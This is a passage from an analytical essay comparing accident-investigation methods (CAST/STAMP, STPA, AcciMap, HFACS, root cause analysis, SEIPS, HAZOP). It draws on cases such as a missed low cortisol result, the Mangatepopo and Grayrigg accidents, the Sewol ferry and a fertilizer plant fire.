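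Black therefore meant either that a result was normal or that nobody had set a limit for it. The presurgical clinician believed that a low cortisol would appear in red, as most abnormal results did, and may have misread 0.5 as 5.0. No software failed, and the display worked as its designers intended.

The table condenses the team's findings at each level of the control structure.

| Controller | Part in the event | Probable belief | Gap in feedback |
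|---|---|---|---|
| Presurgical clinician | Missed the low result | An abnormal result would be red | Normal and unchecked results looked the same |
| Urgent care staff | Missed it again | The presurgical clinician had already checked the tests | No flag, and no reason given for the test |
| Oncologist and surgeon | Did not act on the result | Whoever orders a test deals with it | No strong check that they review tests ordered by others |
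| Laboratory | Set no flag for cortisol | Clinicians read the notes | No information on which screens clinicians used |
| Hospital administration | Set appointment schedules with no time reserved for reading results | The schedule balanced safety and workload | Complaints with no specific incident attached |
| Regulators | Left the rules on flags ambiguous | Hospitals would do more than the minimum | No count of missing flags |

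The missing flag had caused no known harm for 15 years. For most of that time, the people ordering cortisol tests were mainly hormone specialists, who scheduled them for the morning and could read the numbers unaided. Two years before the event, the hospital made cortisol a standard test before surgery for patients who had received immunotherapy. General clinicians now ordered it, at whatever time of day the patient came in. Their training explained why low cortisol was dangerous but gave no detailed guidance on interpreting results, and nobody checked whether the display suited the new users. Shell made a similar mistake with its catalyst when it continued a practice after the conditions that had made it safe changed.

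The team also found a loop that helps to explain why the hospital learned so little. Leaders of the presurgical clinicians had complained repeatedly that time pressure was leading to mistakes, but administrators treated the complaints as subjective because no adverse event supported them. The hospital's root cause analyses, including this one, could not provide that support because they stopped at the clinician and never named the schedule as a contributory factor. Root cause analysis was part of the hospital's control structure, as the main way for management to learn about danger, and the information it provided was incomplete.

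The evidence about the schedule is less clear than the evidence about the loop. Thomas and colleagues' slides describe back-to-back 30-minute consultations with no time to review results. The full report adds that the department tried to give each clinician only one patient an hour, with about 20 minutes in the room and 40 for documentation, follow-up and other work. That is tight for someone meeting a patient for the first time, and this clinician was also running the unit that day. But these constraints do not establish that the clinician lacked the few seconds needed to read one number.

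The most useful discovery came from asking how anyone would know that a flag was missing. The team asked for a script to count the flags and found that 15 percent of the common presurgical tests had no working flag, although people at the hospital had thought that nearly every common test had one. (The slides apply the figure to all common laboratory tests, but the report says the proportion outside presurgical testing is unknown.) The hospital's own analysis had treated cortisol as a special case, so the hospital fixed only the cortisol test.

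The federal laboratory rules at the top of the structure date from the time of paper reports. They cover the official laboratory report, which clinicians seldom open, and give the laboratory regulator no authority over the summary screens that clinicians use. A different agency certifies electronic record systems, but its checks do not explicitly evaluate safety. The team asked two inspectors whether the cortisol display met the rules. One would have cited the hospital for the missing flag, and the other would have passed the display because the range was in a note.

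### Comparing the remedies

After the root cause analysis, the hospital set the software to flag any cortisol result outside the morning range, whatever the time of day. Thomas and colleagues criticize this change because it can misclassify afternoon results. A normal afternoon result of 4 now appears as low, while one of 21.2, which is too high, gets no flag and is displayed beside the morning range as though that range applied.

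This criticism is right but somewhat unfair to the hospital. The change would flag the patient's result of 0.5 and every other low afternoon result, because any result below the true afternoon limit of 3 is also below the morning limit of 5. Afternoon results between 3 and 5 would cause false alarms. The change misses only high afternoon results, and presurgical staff were testing these patients for low cortisol. The hospital's remedy probably works for the danger that led to the investigation, provided that clinicians do not start ignoring the flag because of false alarms.

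The MIT team recommends splitting the test into separate morning and afternoon orders, each with its own range, as other hospitals have done. This solution is better but slower, because the hospital had frozen such changes until it installed a new record system the following year. The team also recommends displaying normal results in green, so that black always means the software has not checked the value. This would help with all the unflagged tests at once, including any not yet found.

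The report contains dozens of recommendations. The hospital should give presurgical clinicians more time and nursing support, track how many tests lack flags, and stop using productivity measures that penalize careful work. Regulators should require displays to distinguish an unchecked result from a normal one. Hospitals should compare their flagging practices.

A more adventurous proposal would require clinicians who order a test without a flag to enter their own limits first. The presurgical clinician thought that the lower limit for cortisol was 5, which is wrong for an afternoon sample but would still have flagged this result. Someone with a worse misunderstanding could enter a limit that hides an abnormal value, and clinicians would have more typing to do. The team argues that a wrong limit is easier to detect than an overlooked result, but admits that the idea needs more research.

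Many of the other recommendations are to define a process or investigate further, as were many of Leveson's at Moerdijk. The oncologist and surgeon were unavailable for interview, so the report can offer only possible reasons for their silence, and it recommends that the quality assurance group investigate the oncologist's part. The hospital had left the same gap. CAST exposed it by placing both doctors in the control structure, whereas the hospital had assumed that whoever ordered a test was responsible for it.

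The extra findings came partly from the MIT team's independence, federal funding and ability to question inspectors. A hospital investigating itself has little reason to look for causes it cannot control. A root cause analysis with 22 interviews and the same freedom might also have extended to the laboratory and the regulators. But interviews alone would probably not have revealed the 15 percent figure, since the people interviewed believed that flags were almost never missing. The team found it because CAST requires an analyst to ask what each controller believes and what feedback could correct that belief.

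The time and training that CAST requires may limit how many hospitals can use it. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the interviews took about 20 hours and the analysis about 10, not counting writing and reviewing the report. They expect medical staff to need much less time, because the outside analysts first had to learn how the hospital worked. But hospital staff would have to learn CAST, whereas these analysts included its inventor. In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, an MIT thesis that Leveson helped to supervise, Wong (2021) found that limits on time and knowledge restrict the method's use in healthcare. In one English survey, only 16 of 29 mental health trusts gave their investigators protected time for any kind of investigation.

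### England changes its framework

England has moved further away from root cause analysis than most countries. Its National Health Service (NHS) set up a national incident reporting system in 2003. Louch and colleagues recount that within about ten years critics were saying that reporting had become an industry, and that services "collect too much and do too little". The Serious Incident Framework, introduced in 2010 and updated by the NHS in 2015, was meant to focus effort on the incidents that mattered most. It set a threshold for a serious incident, recommended root cause analysis, and gave investigators 60 working days to complete a comprehensive report. The definition of a serious incident alone ran to almost two pages, according to *Closing investigations*.

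The old problems continued. Of the 29 mental health trusts in the survey, 27 relied mainly on root cause analysis, and many trained their investigators below the recommended standard. Six of 48 reports on suicides at one trust identified no root cause. Mosley and Forsyth, two of the officials responsible for the replacement, wrote that national reviews, patients, families and staff had all provided evidence that organizations struggled to meet the framework's requirements.

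The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) began with a trial version for early adopters in 2020. The full version followed in August 2022, and the NHS made it mandatory for all trusts from autumn 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026). NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* abolishes the category of serious incident and its threshold. Trusts must still investigate some kinds of event, but otherwise they choose to investigate where they would learn most. The aim is to do fewer full investigations and put more effort into improvement.

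Investigators now generally use SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, a systems approach that differs from both CAST and AcciMap. It sorts the influences on an incident into six groups: people, tasks, tools and technology, organization, internal environment and external environment. An investigator using it on the cortisol case would probably list the results screen under tools, the appointment schedule under organization and the federal rules under external environment. That would be better than blaming a hurried clinician, but the six headings do not by themselves lead the investigator to ask what the laboratory believed about clinicians' reading habits, or why nothing had ever corrected that belief.

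### Early results from England

*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) is the best available comparison of the old and new investigations. It covers one large mental health trust that adopted PSIRF in 2023. In the year before, the trust completed 28 comprehensive investigations using root cause analysis, and the study includes seven of these, chosen at random. In a year under the new framework, the trust completed seven, all using SEIPS, and the study includes every one.

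Two researchers scored the reports from 0 to 2 on each of eight criteria. The average rose from 1.09 to 1.73. Involvement of patients and families improved most, from 0.86 to the maximum of 2, and the scores for using a systems approach and for the quality of recommendations also rose clearly. Reports were somewhat better at treating human error as a symptom of a wider problem and at avoiding the language of blame, but with so few reports these differences could be due to chance. The scoring tool also favors the new method, because it was designed for systems-based investigations. It can show that investigators are following PSIRF, but not that their conclusions are better.

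The recommendations changed less than the reports did. The researchers sorted the recommendations into three tiers: removing the hazard, designing a control that does not depend on people's behavior, and administrative measures such as training and policies.

| | Root cause analysis | PSIRF |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 7 | 7 |
| Hazard removed or replaced | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Design controls | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
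| Administrative measures | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |

The share of weak recommendations rose slightly, and their number more than doubled. The new reports also contained more recommendations from the two stronger tiers, 15 compared with 10 in the old reports. Whether this is progress depends on what a trust does with about 19 recommendations per report. If staff spend their time rewriting policies, the few stronger changes may get less attention than before.

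With both methods, investigators most often recommended reminding staff of an existing policy or standard. As investigators started to look at the organization, the share of recommendations to update a policy or procedure rose from 5 percent to 18 percent.

The study cannot isolate the effect of the method. All seven PSIRF investigations concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, whereas the earlier group included a medication error and a physical illness that got worse. Fewer investigations may also have left more time for each. The three tiers come from industrial safety, where hazards tend to stay in one place. A hospital can replace a dangerous fitting, but it is much harder to engineer away the risk that a patient living at home will attempt suicide. Some of the weak recommendations may therefore reflect the nature of mental healthcare more than poor investigation.

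Staff seem positive about the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) but want more resources and support, according to *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift* (2025) from HSSIB, England's national investigation body for healthcare. HSSIB's evidence includes feedback from hundreds of people who attended its own training courses (*Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*), and they may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues. The RESPONSE Study, based at the University of Leeds, is evaluating the framework nationally. The evidence published so far concerns how people investigate and does not show whether fewer patients come to harm.

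### Leveson against Safety-II

English policy also draws on Safety-II, Erik Hollnagel's rival to Leveson's approach. Under the traditional approach, which Hollnagel calls Safety-I, safety means the absence of accidents, and organizations learn mainly by investigating them. Under Safety-II, they study how everyday work usually goes right. Hollnagel argues that people succeed because they keep adjusting what they do to the circumstances, and that the same adjustments occasionally lead to harm. An organization that looks only at its accidents therefore learns from a small and unusual sample of its work.

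Supporters of Safety-II distinguish work as done from work as imagined by managers and described in procedures. Challinor and colleagues think this distinction helps explain the weak recommendations in their study. An investigator who compares a clinician's actions with the written procedure will find a departure and recommend a reminder, while one who knows how the ward normally runs can ask why the procedure does not fit.

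In *Safety-III* (2026), Leveson rejects Hollnagel's account of the history. She argues that the mainly reactive approach he calls Safety-I has never prevailed in any industry, including healthcare, because the main effort has always gone into preventing losses. Her own approach, which she calls Safety-III for convenience, combines the engineering practice of designing safety into a system from the start with the systems theory behind STAMP.

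She is persuasive about engineering. As the discussion of the 737 MAX illustrated, aircraft designers spend years analysing hazards before anyone flies, even when they do it badly. Her claim about healthcare fits less well with the cortisol report, which she co-wrote. The hospital in that report matches Hollnagel's description of Safety-I rather well. It commonly put off improvements until an adverse event justified the expense, and it needed an incident report or an adverse event before it would change a flag.

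The two approaches would also lead a hospital to act differently. For Hollnagel, a clinician who scans a long list of results for red numbers is making a sensible adjustment that nearly always works, and the hospital should understand it before trying to change it. For Leveson, the hospital has let a safety constraint, that clinicians can recognize dangerous results, depend on a color that is sometimes uninformative. She would change the display, because even a skillful clinician cannot see a limit that the laboratory never entered.

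Studying success could easily have missed this danger. Fifteen years of cortisol testing without a known adverse event looked like a safe practice, and for the specialists who ordered most of the tests it probably was. But someone watching the presurgical clinicians work could have noticed that they almost never opened the notes, before any patient fell ill. The MIT team in effect recommends such a study by asking the hospital to monitor how often clinicians open the notes and how often they overlook abnormal values. Leveson and Hollnagel would both need this information, Leveson to check an assumption in the control structure and Hollnagel to understand how the work gets done.

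## The same accident analysed by several methods

Several studies have analysed the same accident using different methods, different analysts or both, unlike the comparison at the English mental health trust.

### The Mangatepopo gorge drownings

On 15 April 2008 a flash flood caught ten students, their teacher and an outdoor centre instructor as they walked in the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand. Six students and the teacher drowned. *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compares AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS analyses of the accident, each done by a different analyst.

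HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, is a checklist that Shappell and Wiegmann published in 2001 for aviation accidents. It turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into a set of categories on four levels:

- **Unsafe acts:** errors of skill, decision or perception, and violations of rules.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** the physical surroundings, the technology, teamwork, and people's mental and physical state.
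- **Unsafe supervision:** inadequate supervision, badly planned work, known problems left uncorrected, and violations by supervisors.
- **Organizational influences:** resources, climate and processes.

With HFACS, an analyst assigns each finding to a category and can then count categories across hundreds of accidents, which probably explains much of the method's popularity. In *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found 43 published studies using HFACS, 20 using AcciMap and six using STAMP. In the HFACS studies that reported category counts, covering 4,456 accidents, analysts found skill-based errors in about 54 percent of accidents and a problem with organizational climate in about 9 percent. A statistical study by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that HFACS was better at predicting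 unsafe acts than at predicting factors on its higher levels.

The Mangatepopo AcciMap had 61 factors, according to Hulme and colleagues. Of these, 32 concerned equipment, surroundings, physical events and people's actions, 25 concerned the centre's managers, and only four concerned regulators or government. Salmon and Cornelissen described the map for the outdoor industry in Outdoors Queensland's *Understanding Accidents in the Great Outdoors*. The six findings in the table below, and their AcciMap levels, come from that article. The last two columns illustrate how an analyst might treat the same findings with the other methods, and do not reproduce the 2012 analyses.

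| Finding | AcciMap level | HFACS category | STAMP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor went into the gorge despite the conditions | People and physical events | Decision error | What did she believe about the weather? |
| Her radio was not waterproof and had poor reception | Equipment and surroundings | Technological environment | How could the centre learn that she was in trouble? |
| Field manager did not check the weather map on the back of a fax | Operational management | Inadequate supervision | What feedback did he have about the forecast? |
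| He cancelled the downstream trip without telling others | Operational management | Inadequate supervision | Why did his decision not reach the instructor? |
| The centre used one instructor per activity at busy times | Company management | Organizational resources | Who decided that one was enough, and why? |
| No body licensed outdoor centres | Regulators | None in the original version | Who was supposed to control the centre? |

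The original HFACS has no place for the missing licensing body, because its highest level is the organization itself. Eight of the 43 studies added a fifth level for such factors. HFACS also puts both of the field manager's mistakes in one category, although preventing them would require different changes. The AcciMap includes the regulator and shows how the factors are connected, but unlike STAMP it does not require the analyst to ask what the instructor believed.

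Salmon and colleagues found significant differences between the three outputs. They recommended an AcciMap with a list of industry-specific failure types, which would combine the AcciMap's range with HFACS's standard categories. But each method had its own analyst, so some of the differences could have come from the analysts rather than the methods. The source was also unusually helpful, which left less opportunity for any method to improve on it. The inquiry team had set out to identify every weakness or failure, and *Learning from the Mangatepopo tragedy* notes that the official reports found no single error that caused the deaths.

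### The Grayrigg derailment

On 23 February 2007 a British express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg, in Cumbria, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people. Points have two movable rails that direct trains from one track to another, and metal bars hold these rails the right distance apart. After a joint on one bar failed, passing wheels began to strike a movable rail. The remaining bars broke, the rail shifted, and the train's wheels climbed off the track.

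A local manager should have inspected the points five days earlier. He had agreed to combine a routine visual check with his own supervisory inspection, partly because staff and access to the track were limited, and then forgot the part that covered the points. Nobody noticed at the next day's review meeting, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, reanalysed the official report to find out whether the Swiss cheese model was obsolete. They compared AcciMap and STAMP with a model that the ATSB had developed from the Swiss cheese model and used in its investigations since 2002. The ATSB model has five levels: the events of the accident, individual actions, local conditions, the organization's controls on risk, and organizational influences. Underwood did the ATSB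 and STAMP analyses, and Waterson did the AcciMap. They then reviewed each other's work and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

The ATSB chart contained few individual actions and many local conditions and inadequate controls. It traced many of the inadequate controls to how Network Rail, which runs the tracks, managed maintenance. The AcciMap included much of the same material, and 31 of its 56 factors were at the level of people and physical events. Waterson left the government row empty because the official report had no information for it.

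The STAMP analysis produced a control structure, a timeline, and separate accounts of what the main controllers did and why. Underwood had to treat Network Rail's higher managers as one controller because the official report did not distinguish them. He also could not tell whether the company's reorganizations since 2002 had moved it closer to an accident. STAMP did not cause either gap, but an analyst has to draw a control structure to discover that the report leaves out who managed what.

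Underwood and Waterson concluded that all three methods took a systems approach but that STAMP did so most explicitly. They thought that neither the ATSB chart nor the AcciMap showed how missing feedback had affected managers' decisions. This seems slightly unfair to the ATSB chart, which has boxes for underreported faults and for an information system poorly set up to analyse them. Investigators can record missing feedback in the ATSB model, but only STAMP requires them to look for it.

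The STAMP analysis took about twice as long as either of the others. Its results filled several documents, whereas each of the other analyses fitted on a single chart that a non-specialist could follow. Underwood and Waterson expected that an AcciMap accompanied by Rasmussen's diagrams of decision-makers and communication would have taken about as long as STAMP. They found all three methods demanding to learn and had to make awkward classification decisions with each. With STAMP, for example, they sometimes found it hard to separate the reason for an unsafe decision from its context.

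Underwood and Waterson rated the reliability of STAMP and the ATSB model as moderate and that of AcciMap as low. These are judgments based mainly on how much guidance each method offers, and they acknowledge that they did not test the ratings. They had also chosen Rasmussen and Svedung's original instructions over Branford's later guidelines, which are largely intended to make AcciMaps more consistent.

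They concluded that the Swiss cheese model remains viable and that the newer methods are an evolution rather than a revolution. They suggested the ATSB model for working investigators, STAMP for researchers, and AcciMap for either. This is sensible advice for a transport agency short of time, but the study is a weak defence of Swiss cheese itself. The ATSB had changed the model considerably and based its chart on the AcciMap, and Underwood added a sixth level for the regulator, as the ATSB had sometimes done. The comparison shows that investigators can build a good systems method on top of Swiss cheese, but not that the plain model would have led them to the same findings.

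The two researchers also left out the recommendations stage, so we don't know whether the choice of method would have changed what the railway did. They say that ideally each of them would have analysed the accident independently with every method, but they lacked the resources. Because they reached a consensus, we can't tell how much, if at all, they disagreed beforehand.

### Four analyses of the Sewol

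The South Korean ferry *Sewol* capsized on 16 April 2014, killing 304 of the 476 people on board. Several groups analysed the disaster separately. Lee, Moh and colleagues (2017) drew an AcciMap in *Applying the AcciMap methodology to investigate the tragic Sewol Ferry accident*. *A STAMP-based causal analysis of the Korean Sewol ferry accident* (2016) used STAMP, as did Kwon's MIT thesis (2015), *System Theoretic Safety Analysis of the Sewol-Ho Ferry Accident in South Korea*, which Leveson supervised.

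In *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018) compared two existing AcciMap studies of the disaster with two existing STAMP studies. To assess reliability, they measured how much the causal factors overlapped between the two studies that used the same method. The overlap was 65 percent for STAMP and 38 percent for AcciMap. To assess validity, they measured the overlap between the factors found with STAMP and those found with AcciMap, which was as low as 8 percent.

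Such percentages depend partly on what counts as a match. Researchers have to decide, for example, whether "inadequate crew training" on one list is the same factor as "no evacuation drills" on another. *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), an earlier version of the comparison, reported 61 percent for STAMP and 31 percent for AcciMap from the same four studies. The accident and the number of analyses had not changed, so the figures moved by four and seven points because of how the researchers compared the analyses.

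The overlap percentage also depends on the choice of denominator. Hulme and colleagues counted 29 factors in one *Sewol* AcciMap and 28 in another. With lists of that length, an overlap of 38 percent means about 16 shared factors if we divide by the number of distinct factors across both lists, but about 11 if we divide by the average length of a list.

The 8 percent figure does not measure validity in the usual sense of whether the results are correct, because two methods can agree on a mistaken cause. They can also describe the same fact in ways that do not match, because an AcciMap mostly lists events, decisions and conditions, while a STAMP analysis lists flaws in control. At Mangatepopo, "radio failed in the gorge" and "no feedback from the instructor to the centre" could both refer to the same radio. The low figure suggests that an organization would get a very different list of causes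 if it changed methods, but it does not show which list to trust.

Filho and colleagues attribute the gap between 65 and 38 percent to STAMP's greater structure. This is plausible, since two analysts who must both examine the coast guard's responsibilities are likely to find some of the same problems. But some of the agreement may be easy to achieve. In the 2016 STAMP analysis, Hulme and colleagues classified 25 of the 52 flaws as unenforced safety constraints. Analysts who take their constraints from the same shipping rules will agree on many of them without explaining why anyone broke the rules.

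Two analyses per method also give only one pair to compare. The lower AcciMap figure could be due solely to one team reading different sources or wanting a shorter diagram. We cannot estimate from one pair how much the overlap would vary among other analysts, so we cannot tell whether a gap of 27 points is unusual. A later experiment with 30 analysts provides better evidence.

Filho and colleagues also compared recommendations. In the 2018 version, the STAMP studies made a wider range of recommendations across several levels, while those in the AcciMap studies tended to address the system as a whole. The 2017 version attributed the recommendations to each analyst's focus and knowledge. The method and the analyst could both have influenced the recommendations, and four studies are too few to separate their effects.

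### Three teams, one method

Igene, Johnson and Long (2021), in *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, had three teams of five analyse the same accident with the same method, Branford's version of AcciMap. The participants were patient safety and risk staff from the Scottish health service who had experience with root cause analysis but had not used AcciMap. They received an hour of training and had two hours for the analysis.

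The case came from an American hospital. A 67-year-old woman who had come in for an examination of the blood vessels in her brain underwent an invasive heart procedure intended for another patient with a similar name. Several doctors and nurses missed chances to notice the mistake, and she signed a consent form while feeling sick and reluctant. The teams received a timeline of these events without the original authors' analysis.

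| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors at the level of people and physical events | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Organizational factors | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Causal links | 15 | 31 | 21 |

Only one link appeared in all three maps, from the failure to identify the patient to the wrong procedure. Some of the variation is superficial. Team A combined several failed identity checks into one box, which left its map with fewer factors and links. All three teams noticed that the heart laboratory's computer did not exchange data with the hospital's main system. Team B put this at the physical level and the others at the organizational level. Team A linked it directly to the wrong procedure, while the others linked it to the failure to identify the patient.

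The external level shows a more serious problem. The timeline contained no evidence about government or regulators, but every team of first-time users, working from a template, filled the row with inferences. Teams B and C both suggested waiting times and targets, which are familiar pressures in the British health service, although the hospital was in the United States. Waterson, in contrast, had left his government row empty when he had no information for it.

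The study probably understates how consistent trained analysts would be. Several participants wanted more time and training, and the case report contained little about the organization. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the AcciMap 4.4 as a communication tool but 2.2 for showing the timeline of events. Salmon and Cornelissen had told the outdoor industry that AcciMap needs little training. These results suggest that people can quickly learn to draw an AcciMap but need longer to learn to draw one that resembles another team's.

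Igene's doctoral thesis, *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity of a proposed Medi-Socio AcciMap taxonomy* (2021), tested the remedy that Salmon and colleagues had proposed after Mangatepopo. Health professionals analysed a drug overdose using either the standard AcciMap or one with a list of healthcare categories. Reliability and validity were both lower with the list. Only three professionals used each version, so this is weak evidence against categories in general, but having more categories to choose from may give analysts more ways to differ. *The big picture on accident causation* (2020), however, recommends a standard classification of factors for future AcciMaps.

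### Whether disagreement is a defect

We should expect some disagreement if accidents have many causes and analysts notice different ones. Only Team B recorded that the patient felt sick when she gave consent, and only Team C recorded that the other patient's procedure had already been delayed for two days. Both facts are in the timeline, and a hospital would learn more by combining the maps than by choosing one.

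If every factor on two lists is real, and each analyst independently finds the same proportion *p* of all the real factors, then the share of the combined list that appears on both lists is *p*/(2 − *p*). An overlap of 38 percent would mean that each analyst had found about 55 percent of the real factors, and that combining their lists raised this to about 80 percent.

But low overlap can come from mistakes. If two analysts listed the same 16 real factors and each added 12 different mistaken ones, their overlap would be 40 percent. Their combined list would contain 24 mistakes and no real factor that either analyst had missed. The overlap figure cannot distinguish these cases, so somebody has to check the unshared factors against the evidence. In the hospital case, the patient's sickness would pass this check and the government targets would not.

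The argument that disagreement is a defect is strongest when an organization commissions only one analysis, as most do. Team B would tell a hospital to make its computer systems share information and to halt any procedure without proper consent. Team C would tell it to introduce safety briefings and a consent policy, but would not mention the computers. Neither set of recommendations is foolish, but what the hospital spent money on would depend on who did the analysis.

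Disagreement between analysts also matters when researchers add up results from many accidents. An Australian reporting system for outdoor activities has combined 226 incidents from 43 organizations in one AcciMap. If coders use the categories differently, a rise in "inadequate supervision" may reflect only a change of coders. Combining everyone's ideas does not solve this, because the counts are useful only if different coders would classify the same incident in the same way.

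Disagreement between analysts does little harm when someone checks and merges their findings, but it makes a single unchecked analysis less reliable. Even merging cannot add what every analyst missed. All three Scottish teams agreed that staff had failed to identify the patient, yet none recommended reviewing the hospital's identification policy or training. That was the first recommendation in the outside review that Igene and colleagues used for comparison.

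## Trials against established methods

Nearly every organization considering CAST already has methods that its staff know, probably root cause analysis for accidents and HAZOP or fault trees for new designs. To justify a change, the new method has to find important causes that the present ones miss. Researchers have looked for such causes at a nuclear regulator, on naval supply ships and in a fertilizer plant, although the fertilizer study and one of the two ship studies tested STPA instead of CAST.

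### The nuclear regulator's workshops

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants. After certain events, the company running a plant sends the NRC a licensee event report and may also do a root cause analysis. The NRC wanted to learn more from such events, especially about digital control systems. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a project to find out whether NRC staff could learn CAST and whether it would help them.

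The project manager invited more than 60 people, from summer hires to staff with over 20 years' experience. In the seminars, they learned CAST and practised it in five randomly assigned groups, using a fictional accident based on real incidents. In the workshops, groups of two to five people applied CAST to two real events. An expert facilitator answered questions and, after each step, reviewed each group's results with everyone. At the end, participants compared their findings with the official event reports and root cause analyses.

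Thomas and colleagues noted that most of their findings did not appear in the official results. The missing causes included the reasons for people's unsafe actions, wrong assumptions by operators and engineers, weaknesses in the engineering methods that had let those assumptions through, and management and organizational factors. Leveson and Rose found the same kinds of cause at Moerdijk and in the 737 MAX. But Thomas and colleagues do not name the two events or list the individual causes, so readers cannot judge how important the causes were or whether the evidence supported them.

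The project also had no control group. The participants had an expert on hand and instructions to look for organizational causes. Other groups with an equally good facilitator, using root cause analysis carefully, might have found many of the same things. The CAST groups also seem to have started from the official reports, since one participant listed extracting information from a licensee event report among the skills a learner needs. They could therefore build on the earlier investigations, as later analyses usually can. Thomas and colleagues also report what the official investigators missed, but not what the CAST groups missed.

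The project is better evidence about how people learn CAST. Attendance mattered most, followed by experience with investigations, and professional background made little difference. About a third of the participants had to miss some sessions, and several blamed their confusion on this. Others found it hard to keep the analysis at the right level of detail. Beginners who are experts on the equipment sometimes have this trouble, and the suggested remedy is for them to practise first on an accident from another industry. Reading about CAST or watching a presentation did not make people proficient without supervised practice.

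Groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results, but the groups heard one another's results after every step, so this consistency is weak evidence of reliability.

In the surveys, every participant said that the NRC would benefit from performing or requiring CAST. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who made time for voluntary sessions were probably already sympathetic, and a yes-or-no question did not let them say that the benefit was real but too small to justify the cost. In the written comments, one participant asked for a "blank slate" example showing that CAST was at least as good as current methods. Another said that the hard part was getting enough information to explain an event, and doubted that licensee event reports were the best material.

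According to the project's conclusions, CAST would be a suitable complement to the NRC's existing work, particularly in inspections and event reviews, but introducing it would take more investment and a more proactive approach. The staff recommended choosing some projects that might benefit and training people to the level needed for real events, since the project had provided only a basic introduction.

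### Two studies of naval supply ships

In late July 2014, two offshore supply vessels collided. Both had dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses sensors and thrusters to control a ship's position and heading. The original investigators from the Navy Programs organization used root cause analysis. Mackovjak (2016) reanalysed the accident with CAST in *Systems theoretic accident analysis of an offshore supply vessel collision* and compared the results of the two analyses.

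His thesis repeats the criticism that root cause analysis often looks for a broken component or a wrong action shortly before the accident. He used CAST to look instead for ways to improve how the organizations involved ran the ships.

The difference matters for ships like these because owners tend to make dynamic positioning safer by adding spare equipment. Abrecht (2016), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to an Offshore Supply Vessel Dynamic Positioning*, studied naval supply vessels whose systems could hold position after almost any single fault. The vessels could follow another ship automatically, or the crew could steer with a joystick while the computer assisted. If the crew believes the ship is following automatically when it is waiting for the joystick, a spare thruster will not help, because nothing has broken.

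Mackovjak's thesis is weak evidence that CAST beats root cause analysis. Comparing the methods was secondary to his main aim of demonstrating CAST. Other people had already investigated the collision, and Leveson was his adviser. His description of root cause analysis also fits a hurried investigation better than one that follows OSHA's advice. The Navy could reasonably have taken his thesis as a reason to investigate management more thoroughly, with whichever method its investigators knew.

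Abrecht's study was about predicting hazards, but unlike the nuclear project, it compared STPA's results with earlier analyses by other people. They had analysed the ships with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. Abrecht found that STPA identified every component failure in those analyses, as well as many safety problems that they had missed or not dealt with adequately.

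This result counters the reasonable worry that an analyst using systems methods will focus on organizations and software and overlook an ordinary broken part. It is weaker evidence that the additional problems are worth finding, because the same student did both the STPA analysis and the comparison, again under Leveson's supervision, and a longer list of hazards may not make a ship much safer.

### The fertilizer plant

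The most careful of these studies is *Comparative Analysis of Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) and Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a 2022 conference paper by Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas. In a HAZOP, a team works through a plant's design and considers deviations from the intended operation, such as no flow in a pipe. An STPA team looks for unsafe control actions, as a CAST analyst does, but does so before an accident happens.

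The study concerned a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant. According to Leveson, a qualified HAZOP team with very experienced leaders analysed the system before the plant opened, and independent reviewers checked the work for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about alarms, automatic safety cut-offs, controls and procedures. The plant had a hydrogen fire after it began operating.

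The HAZOP team had missed the requirement that the valve supplying seal gas close when the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down automatically. This omission contributed to the fire.

A separate STPA team then analysed the same system. Its members had over a decade of experience with their method but knew the plant less well than the HAZOP team. They did not know about the fire and could use only information available before the plant opened. According to the paper's abstract on MIT's list of publications, the STPA results included the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that the plant's operators discovered only afterwards.

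This design avoids several problems with the earlier comparisons. The STPA team could not use hindsight, the HAZOP was a professional analysis rather than a classroom exercise, and the test was a real accident, which neither team had chosen. It is also plausible that STPA would help find this hazard, because analysts using it ask what each controller must do and when, and the team had to notice that a shutdown in one place required a valve to close in another. Leveson also lists operators' wrong assumptions about automation and conflicting commands from different controllers among the things the HAZOP team handled inadequately.

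However, the choice of plant is a serious weakness. Before the STPA team began, the fire had already shown that the HAZOP team had missed something. HAZOP had therefore failed the most important test, and STPA could not do worse on it.

Suppose that any competent team, using either method, finds 80 percent of the hazards that will later cause accidents, and that different teams miss different ones at random. If researchers pick a hazard that one HAZOP team missed, a new team has an 80 percent chance of finding it, whether it uses STPA or HAZOP. The chance would be lower if some hazards were hard for every team to see. The researchers needed a second HAZOP team, also unaware of the fire, to separate the benefit of STPA from the benefit of a second look.

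The comparison could also have included plants that had an accident after using STPA. One plant and one fire are not enough to tell how often the opposite result would occur. Leveson's account does not give the number of STPA recommendations. A plant has to evaluate every recommendation, so it matters whether the useful one was among 50 or 1,000.

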